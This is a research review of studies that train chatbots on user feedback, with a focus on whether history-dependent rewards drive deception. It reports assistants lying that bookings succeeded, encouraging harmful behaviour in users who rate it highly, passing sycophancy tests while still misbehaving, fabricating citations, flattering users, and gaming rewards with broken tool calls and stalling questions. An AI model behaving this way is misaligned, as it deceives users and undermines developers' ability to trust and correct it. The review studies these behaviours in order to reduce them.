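In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used people's reactions to chatbots as a training signal. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They computed seven rewards from the text and gave them similar weights. Five were based on the user's behavior: positive sentiment, an improvement in mood, a long conversation, many words typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha". The other two rewarded replies that were close in meaning to the user's message and replies that asked a question.

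The new chatbots learned only from these recordings, without trying out replies on users. Plain Q-learning produced a chatbot that asked a question in every turn and made every reply the maximum length, using phrases such as "where did you say to me?". A penalty for diverging from the pre-trained model kept the language fluent, and the chatbots became more polite, supportive and cheerful.

Crowdworkers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five qualities, each on a seven-point scale. The ratings added up to 14.67 for the best version with the penalty and 11.91 for plain Q-learning. Compared with the pre-trained model, the trained chatbots drew more of the positive reactions that the researchers measured as signs of enjoyment, but their quality ratings were no higher.

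Two of the rewards depend on the whole conversation. One grows with the conversation's length. The other depends on whether the user's happiest message came after the unhappiest one, and no sum of separate scores can express that order. But the chatbots kept only the last five utterances, which often didn't show whether the user had already had a low point. This is a case of state aliasing. The length reward also shrinks quickly for earlier utterances. In a conversation of N utterances, utterance n receives γᴺ⁻ⁿN. If γ is 0.5, the discount factor Jaques and colleagues list for training, the ninth of ten utterances receives 5 and the first about 0.02.

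They also trained separate chatbots, each on a single reward. The chatbot trained on sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.40, compared with 13.60 for improvement in mood and 13.57 for length, although the margins of error overlap. The one trained on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful. Laughter and sentiment are reactions to the latest reply, so a turn-level reward was probably enough to make the chatbots cheerful.

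### Comparing whole lessons

Shani and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons between complete conversations. Their algorithm, called Multi-turn Preference Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The current model holds two conversations with a simulated user, both from the same initial prompt.
2. A preference model reads both and estimates the probability that the first is better.
3. A second network learns to predict this final result from the conversation so far.
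4. Replies that lead to a better result than predicted become more likely, with a penalty for straying from a reference model.

In the exact version, the new probability of reply y in state x is

π′(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(ηQ(x, y))

where π is the current policy, μ the reference policy, η the step size and α the strength of the penalty. Q is the expected final preference after the reply, less the expected penalty. If two replies are equally likely under both policies, have Q values of 0.6 and 0.5, and η is 2, their probabilities become 55 and 45 per cent. The experiments used a simpler approximation of this rule.

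The main test, Education Dialogue, simulates a teacher and a student. The teacher does not know beforehand how the student prefers to learn. For example, the student might learn best through discussion while the teacher prefers to lecture. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, chose the better of each pair for the training labels, and judged the final results. The results therefore show how well training matched Gemini Ultra's preferences, which Shani and colleagues state was the goal.

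For turn-level training, the judge compared two replies to the same conversation and had to consider their effect on the whole conversation. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method to the second, for teachers with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

| Comparison | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level RLHF against turn-level RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
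| New algorithm against turn-level RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| New algorithm against conversation-level RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 93–95 per cent figure is a range because the published figures for the two directions, 95.1 and 6.9 per cent, add up to more than 100. The first row is the best measure of what conversation-level feedback adds, since both methods in it use a Bradley-Terry reward model. The new algorithm also replaces the fixed reward with comparisons against the current policy, which accounts for much of its lead.

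A second turn-level baseline tested the argument that a rater can't judge a reply before seeing what follows. For each pair of replies, the researchers continued both conversations to the end and had the judge compare the results. According to a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, this was no better than judging the replies immediately. The model trained on continued conversations won 48.5 per cent of comparisons with the other turn-level model, and it lost 59.2 per cent of comparisons with conversation-level RLHF.

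Shani and colleagues suggest that judgments of continued conversations become outdated because the teacher's later replies change during training. Comparing two replies to the same conversation also cannot show that a different opening would have been better. Neither explanation requires a history-dependent verdict. The judge looked for clear explanations, enthusiasm and encouragement to ask questions, and it could have scored each turn on these and added up the scores. A teacher who asks early how the student likes to learn would still score better in later turns, and only an algorithm that looks ahead would credit the question for those later scores.

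In Car Dealer, the second test, a simulated dealer tries to sell a car for as much as possible. Training directly on the price gave an average reward of 58.4. The new algorithm reached 58.6 with a preference model trained on comparisons, while conversation-level RLHF reached 53.2. Comparisons can therefore replace a numerical reward in this task. The test had no turn-level baseline. Its reward also counts only the price, so a dealer who got a better price by hiding a fault would score higher.

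### Users who cannot see the error

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sampled conversations from a model, filtered them by score and retrained the model on the selected ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users in 160 starting situations per environment. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the average rating became the conversation's score. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and discarded the rest. Training then made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely. All replies in a selected conversation got the same label,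 even if only one of them was responsible for the score.

In one environment, users asked the assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the booking or asked for more details as though it had never called the tool.

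This is the false claim from the promised-check example with a detection probability of zero, because nothing in a two-turn conversation can expose it. It also fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation. But the lie earns its good rating in the turn where it appears, because the user cannot see that it is false. Turn-level training on the same ratings would reward it too, so the problem isn't caused by how she combines the turns.

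Two other environments had conversations of only one turn, so memory of earlier turns can't explain what the assistant learned in them. In one, users described a problem such as gambling or violent urges and wanted encouragement, and the assistant learned to encourage them. In the other, users asked political questions, and the assistant learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

In the environment that comes closest to a history-dependent rating, the assistant advises simulated users on risky choices, such as whether to start smoking. After the assistant's first reply, the user chose whether to take the risk. Users who took it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of later replies. The same second reply could therefore earn a different rating depending on what the first reply had led the user to do. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the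 risk, partly because the assistant stopped mentioning the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also did not train a version that ignored the second rating, so it is unclear how much that rating contributed to the increase.

### Learning whom to deceive

In the environment with personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the others appropriately. The users' profiles described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the assistant did not need these descriptions to target them. When half of the users were gameable and the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target the gameable users even faster.

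Another version removed the profiles and gave both groups the same opening messages, so the assistant had to infer the group from the user's next message. The assistant behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

As in the earlier example of users who want a false statement confirmed, the assistant gets the most reward by giving the harmful reply only to users who seem likely to reward it. The conversation history matters here because it is evidence about the rater's internal state. This differs from cases where an earlier promise changes the rater's opinion of a reply, although in both cases the reward is non-Markovian over the latest message.

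Williams and colleagues also tested two kinds of remedy. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each update. This filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. For personal problems and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the assistant still learned it from the borderline cases that remained.

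Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved models' scores on these tests but hardly improved their behaviour towards users with personal problems. A developer who relied on the tests could therefore conclude that the safety examples had worked.

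Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps did not show significantly more harm than runs with one or two steps. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so we cannot tell from these runs whether longer conversations increase the incentive to manipulate users.

### Penalising false beliefs

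Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model to deceive less. They measure deception by its effect on the listener. Let φ be a list of facts, each marked 1 for true or 0 for false, and let bₜ be the listener's beliefs about them after the speaker's t-th message. After n messages, *belief misalignment* is

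M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

where ‖φ − b‖ counts the facts that the listener has wrong. In one example, a house is big, quiet and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement. The buyer initially believes that it has all five features, which makes two errors. After three honest messages from the seller she has none, so M = (0 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. A positive value means that the conversation left the listener worse informed.

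Another language model estimates the listener's beliefs. This lets the measure detect misleading omissions as well as lies, but it also introduces noise. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate omission with a charity worker who never tells a donor that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. No single message counts as deceptive, yet M is (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25. However, the donor is estimated to believe from the start that the charity has helped 100 children, so this error adds nothing to M. The two errors that raise M appear after the last message, when the donor starts to believe that the charity has high overheads and stops believing in a planned kitchen that the worker has described repeatedly. A sales pitch is unlikely to have these effects, so they probably reflect mistakes in the estimates.

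Still, belief misalignment agrees fairly well with people's judgements. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment. The correlation was 0.74 for the total change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it, and 0.67 for the share of messages that a language model judged deceptive. With 60 dialogues, the 95 per cent interval for the 0.79 figure is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the ranking of the measures is uncertain.

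The researchers then trained a seller based on Llama 3.1 8B to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. The table shows the main results, with misalignment rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
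| KTO, misalignment penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, misalignment penalty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Williams and colleagues used a training method called KTO, while PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Abdulhai and colleagues report that PPO achieved a 77.6 per cent reduction, from the Instruct model's 0.49 to 0.11. The reduction is 74 per cent compared with the model they actually trained, and 56 per cent compared with the much simpler supervised training on filtered dialogues.

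These percentages also depend on where the scale begins. Raw scores in this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a conversation that leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged scores 0.67, so buyers ended up better informed on average even with the Instruct model, which scored 0.49. In that case, the trained seller improved by informing buyers more fully, but a 77.6 per cent fall on this scale does not mean 77.6 per cent fewer deceptions.

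The task reward also fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not be the reason, because the task reward of the version trained only on task reward fell to 0.40 as well. That version's misalignment was 0.44, close to the original 0.42, so the experiment provides little evidence that training on the outcome of conversations makes a model more deceptive.

### A whole-conversation penalty that splits into turns

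Abdulhai and colleagues write the numerator of belief misalignment as a sum of changes from one message to the next, although the metric looks like a conversation-level score. If the listener has two errors at the start, then three, then one, the changes are +1 and −2. Their sum is −1, the final number of errors minus the initial number. Once the state includes the listener's beliefs and the facts, each change depends only on what happens in that turn, and only the division by n depends on the length of the conversation. A developer could therefore penalise each misleading message as soon as it appears. Without a version trained this way, we can't tell whether the improvement required multi-turn training.

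A seller trained on the whole conversation could mislead a buyer early without penalty if it corrects the error before the end, because the correction cancels out the error. If it were trained on each message separately, it would avoid the first false statement but have no reason to set up a later explanation.

Dividing by n also gives a seller who intends to mislead an incentive to prolong the conversation. If the conversation leaves the buyer with one extra error, the penalty is 1/3 when the seller sends three messages but only 1/10 when it sends ten. Dropping the division would remove this incentive.

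### Asking for the verdict later

Another remedy is to have raters wait to judge a conversation until they can see the consequences of the replies, or to simulate this hindsight, as *RLHS* proposes. In the promised-check example, a real check earns a reward of 0.6, and a false claim earns 0.7 − 0.9d, where d is the probability that the rater discovers the claim is false before judging the conversation. If d rises from 0.05 at the end of the conversation to 0.5 by the following week, the reward for the false claim falls from 0.655, slightly above the reward for a real check, to 0.25, well below it.

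In the booking environment, hindsight should work well with real users, because someone who arrives at a theatre without tickets will find out that the assistant lied. Simulated hindsight is harder. A simulator that has only the transcript may generate an outcome in which the user attends the show, so it would also need the tool's error message.

Hindsight is less effective when a false claim usually does no harm. Suppose the unchecked figure is wrong one time in ten, and the rater discovers the false claim only if the figure is wrong. Even if the rater discovers every wrong figure, d is only 0.1, so the false claim earns 0.61, still more than a real check. If acting on a wrong figure lowered the verdict by 2 points instead of 0.9, the false claim would earn 0.5, less than a real check. Raters would therefore have to punish the harmful cases severely enough to make up for the many false claims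 they never discover.

In Education Dialogue, the judge for the second turn-level baseline also saw what happened after each reply, but this did not improve the trained teacher. The result is only weak evidence against hindsight, because the judge saw more of the conversation but no consequences outside it. It does show that better-informed judgments of single replies don't always improve training.

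### The missing controlled comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a history-dependent verdict. Shani and colleagues trained the most relevant baselines, but conversation-level training also let their algorithm look ahead. A cleaner experiment would start with one model and train three versions of it with the same simulated users and the same amount of feedback:

- **Full verdict.** The score depends on the whole conversation and arrives at the end.
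- **Additive verdict.** The score also arrives at the end, but it is a sum of separate scores for each exchange, fitted as closely as possible to the full verdicts.
- **Immediate score.** A judge with the full transcript scores each reply, and training ignores everything that follows.

The first two versions differ only in whether the score can depend on how turns relate to each other. The first and third both receive the history, so comparing them would show the value of looking ahead.

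The promise machine predicts a different result for each training signal. When a check is possible, the full verdict gives reporting it an advantage only if the user was promised one, whereas the additive verdict gives reporting it the same advantage after every opening. Training on the immediate score produces the right closing reply but can produce the wrong choice earlier. If the assistant knows that it cannot open the source, promising a check still earns 0.2 immediately, so the version trained on the immediate score makes the promise and ends with a total of 0.1. The version trained on the full verdict would promise nothing and earn 0.5.

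Researchers could run this test without human raters by building the promise machine into the simulated user. They would then know exactly how the verdict depends on history. A follow-up with human raters could test whether they create the same incentives. The follow-up should also use a stronger model, because the largest one trained in these four experiments had 27 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

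## Simulated long collaborations and deployed assistants

The training experiments mostly used short conversations, which leave little time for a rater's trust to grow or collapse. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a longer collaboration, in which a performer model completes 14 linked tasks for a supervisor model whose opinion of the performer carries over from one task to the next. Real users also form opinions over time, and developers who train models on their reactions have published some of the results.

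### Fourteen tasks for one supervisor

In the main scenario, the performer is a consultant to a software start-up. The first seven tasks cover topics such as the market, user research and funding, and the last seven turn the results into a business model, a roadmap and a launch plan. Each task has a 50 per cent chance of including an event that adds pressure, such as survey data going missing or the chief executive demanding an exaggerated claim.

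The performer has up to three attempts at each task. After every attempt, the supervisor (GPT-5-mini) updates three numbers between −1 and 1, which all start at 0:

- **Trust** reflects how honest and reliable the performer has seemed over the whole collaboration.
- **Satisfaction** mainly reflects the quality of the current attempt. The task is complete once it reaches 0.2.
- **Comfort** reflects how easy the performer is to work with.

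The supervisor then writes feedback without revealing the numbers. It has the last seven interactions word for word and summaries of the earlier ones.

These numbers make explicit the internal state that is hidden in a human rater, but a written prompt determines how they change. According to the prompt, trust might be difficult to recover after serious or repeated deception, but low trust from the past should not reduce the supervisor's satisfaction with an honest new attempt. The researchers chose this dependence on history, just as a designer chooses the transitions of a reward machine, so the simulation can't show how human managers form their opinions.

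After the last task, an auditor (GPT-5) reads the whole record and judges whether each attempt was deceptive. It checks for false information, withheld information and evasive answers, and rates severity from 0 to 4. False information was the most common type of deception.

### Deception, trust and satisfaction

Xu and colleagues ran 11 models 20 times each, with the same sequences of events for every model. The deception rate is the share of attempts that the auditor marked as deceptive.

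| Model | Deception rate | Trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.214 | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.248 | 0.459 | 0.702 |
| Grok 4 | 0.297 | 0.249 | 0.608 |
| o4-mini | 0.313 | 0.056 | 0.427 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.335 | −0.208 | 0.164 |
| o3 | 0.414 | 0.295 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.583 | −0.273 | 0.241 |
| GPT-4o | 0.637 | −0.749 | −0.179 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.652 | −0.677 | −0.123 |
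| gpt-oss-120b | 0.761 | −0.179 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.793 | −0.903 | −0.426 |

More deceptive models earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.80 across the 11 averages (95 per cent interval roughly −0.95 to −0.39).

This correlation partly measures how well two OpenAI models, the supervisor and the auditor, agree when they apply similar rules to the same text. The supervisor's prompt defines trust as an assessment of the performer's honesty and lists the same kinds of deception that the auditor looks for. Under both prompts, presenting outside information as if it came from the company's files also counts as deception. The auditor can also read the supervisor's feedback, so an accusation there may influence its decision, although its prompt asks for an independent judgement.

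Satisfaction is closer to the judgment a developer would train on, and its correlation with deception is about −0.74. Yet o3 received much higher satisfaction and more trust than Claude Sonnet 4, although the auditor flagged almost twice the share of its attempts. A developer who chose between the two by satisfaction would pick the more deceptive model. Even gpt-oss-120b, with a deception rate of 76 per cent, had an average satisfaction above the threshold for completing a task.

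The supervisor may have missed some of the deception that the auditor found, or the work may have been good enough in other respects to make up for it. The auditor may also have flagged harmless statements. The supervisor's scores for the attempts that only the auditor considered deceptive would help distinguish these explanations.

Models that needed more attempts had higher deception rates, with a correlation of 0.72. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models resort to deception when they can't meet the requirements, but the way attempts are counted could also contribute. Low satisfaction leads to more attempts, which can raise the measured deception rate even when the number of affected tasks stays the same. Suppose a model deceives on 4 of the 14 tasks. If the supervisor accepts every first attempt, the deception rate is 4/14, or 29 per cent. If the supervisor rejects the deceptive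 attempts and the model repeats the deception until its three attempts run out, the rate is 12/22, or 55 per cent.

The rates also depend on the scenario and the level of pressure. When Xu and colleagues replaced the consulting work with planning a student hackathon, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o kept the same order, but their deception rates rose to 56, 62 and 89 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 21 per cent with low-pressure events to 48 per cent with critical ones. GPT-4o's rose from 46 to 65 per cent and then fell to 51 at the critical level, where the model sometimes responded by stressing the need for reliable evidence. GPT-4o's standard errors are large enough that this fall could be chance.

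No model was trained on the supervisor's scores. The performers only read the written feedback and tried again, so the study does not show what behaviour training on those scores would reinforce. Differences between models are also a poor guide, because training compares conversations produced by the same model. A better guide would be whether a single model's more deceptive runs received lower scores. Researchers could then fine-tune the model on its highest-scoring runs and audit it again.

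### Chains of deception

Xu and colleagues use "chain of deception" for a gradual drift from the instructions that ends in fabrication unless the supervisor corrects it. In round 3 of their example, Qwen3-235B cited files from earlier tasks without saying so. The files were real, and the supervisor praised the work. Round 4 included an event in which the board wanted proof that the product was ready for large companies. Qwen3 then attributed 33 per cent of customer losses to poor compatibility with other business software, and cited a file that does not contain this figure.

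The case shows a lapse followed by a fabrication, but it doesn't show that the lapse led to the fabrication. The board's demand might have been enough to cause it. To find out, the researchers could rerun the collaboration from round 3 with a correction in place of the praise, much as Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one reply in each conversation and let the conversation continue.

In another case, correction did not help. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro in round 8 to give the round number whenever it cited an earlier document. In round 10, Gemini claimed to have "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability", but again cited an earlier file without its round number. The supervisor pointed this out, but Gemini made the same mistake in round 13. The claim resembles "I have checked this" in the promised-check example, except that here the supervisor could compare the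 claim with the record.

It is harder to tell whether Gemini meant to mislead. The auditor's prompt requires a plausible intent to mislead for advantage. Xu and colleagues argue that the events gave Gemini a motive, so errors related to an event count as strategic. But a model that had lost track of an instruction could produce the same text.

### What the whole record adds

To test whether an auditor needs the whole record, Xu and colleagues compared one that had it with one that judged only the single step after each event. Averaged over four models, the measured deception rate was 50 per cent with the full record and 43 per cent without it, a difference of 7.1 percentage points that the paper reports as 7.1 per cent more deceptive instances. The difference was 12.6 points for GPT-4o, 8.8 for DeepSeek V3, 4.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4 for DeepSeek V3.1. The last two differences are within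 about one standard error.

The comparison may understate or overstate the value of context. The full-context auditor's rates are those in the main results, which cover every attempt, while the other auditor judged only steps that followed an event. Also, a higher count is an improvement only if the extra cases are real.

There is some evidence that the auditor's judgments are accurate when it has context. Three people labelled 155 attempts from ten complete records, and their labels agreed substantially with the auditor's (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). But the researchers report no such figure for the auditor without context, so we can't tell how much the longer record improved accuracy.

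In a separate check, one expert reviewed a record of 16 rounds and disagreed with the auditor only once, over a target value that the performer had proposed and the auditor considered false. The review took three hours. Few raters would spend that long on one conversation, so they could easily miss contradictions that a careful reader would find. In the promised-check example, this corresponds to a low probability of detecting a false claim.

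### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

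The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its account doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the ratings signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

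OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model anyway. The positive reactions show that a model can please users in the short term while behaving in a way that its developer later considers harmful.

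The episode is only indirect evidence about judgments of whole conversations. OpenAI describes its training as rating individual responses to a prompt. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down mid-conversation gives turn-level feedback, which can reflect earlier messages but not what the reply leads to. OpenAI published no comparison of ratings for the same reply after different histories. Agreement can please a user immediately, so a turn-level reward could have produced the same behaviour, as it did in Williams and colleagues' one-turn environments.

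OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), comes closer to an explanation based on history. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would make sense if flattery raised today's rating but lowered trust in later conversations. Neither account contains data on how individual users' ratings changed over time.

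Memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made it worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. If it did, the model may have used its memory to infer what each user wanted to hear, much as the assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to recognise gameable users.

### Thumbs for whole conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, where each rating applies to an entire conversation. It compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in all interactions with the share in interactions that might disempower users, for instance by weakening their judgement.

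Such a comparison can show whether users approve of these conversations more or less than usual, but not why. Suppose people who want someone else to decide for them also give thumbs-up ratings more readily in general. Conversations with a risk of disempowerment would then have higher approval even if every user would have been just as happy with a reply that helped them decide for themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ratings of such replies.

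### Satisfaction in the next message

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, so developers may try to infer satisfaction from what they write. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the user's next message after a reply as Good, Bad or Unknown, depending on whether the user seemed satisfied. Good messages were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The increase could reflect better replies or more agreeable ones.

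The labels are very noisy. On 149 messages from public chatbot conversations, the average kappa between two human annotators was only 0.20, and GPT-5's kappa with the most common human label was 0.14. The annotators did not see the assistant's replies, which may have made the task harder. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that inferring a user's hidden satisfaction from text alone is inherently difficult.

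They also compared the labels with about 60,000 thumbs ratings from users, 86 per cent of which were positive. After a thumbs up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labelled Good as Bad. After a thumbs down, the two labels were about equally likely. Because most ratings were positive, these figures imply that roughly half or more of the Bad messages followed a thumbs up. A developer who treated every Bad label as a complaint would often penalise a reply that the user had liked.

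A reward based on the user's next message also can't be computed for the last reply in a conversation, because the classifier has no next message to read. If the assistant delivers the final text without the promised check and the user leaves, the broken promise would have no effect on the reward unless the user came back to complain.

### Rewards from live use in 2026

Some developers now train directly on such reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, releases versions of its coding model Composer to users, observes their responses and combines them into rewards. These signals include whether the user keeps an edit and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message, according to Daily Dose of DS, which dates the post to March 2026. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

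According to a summary of the post on daily.dev, edits lasted more often and dissatisfied follow-ups became about 3 per cent less common. The model also learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Both habits could arise from rewards for single actions. If only an edit can earn a negative reward, asking a question is safer for the model, whatever happened earlier in the session. Judging the whole session might discourage needless questions, because they waste the user's time and become more irritating as they accumulate.

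None of these disclosures isolates the effect of a history-dependent reward. A company that updates its model this often could compare full and additive verdicts on real sessions. It could randomly assign users to a version trained on each and measure how often each version keeps its promises, repeats itself or claims work it has not done.
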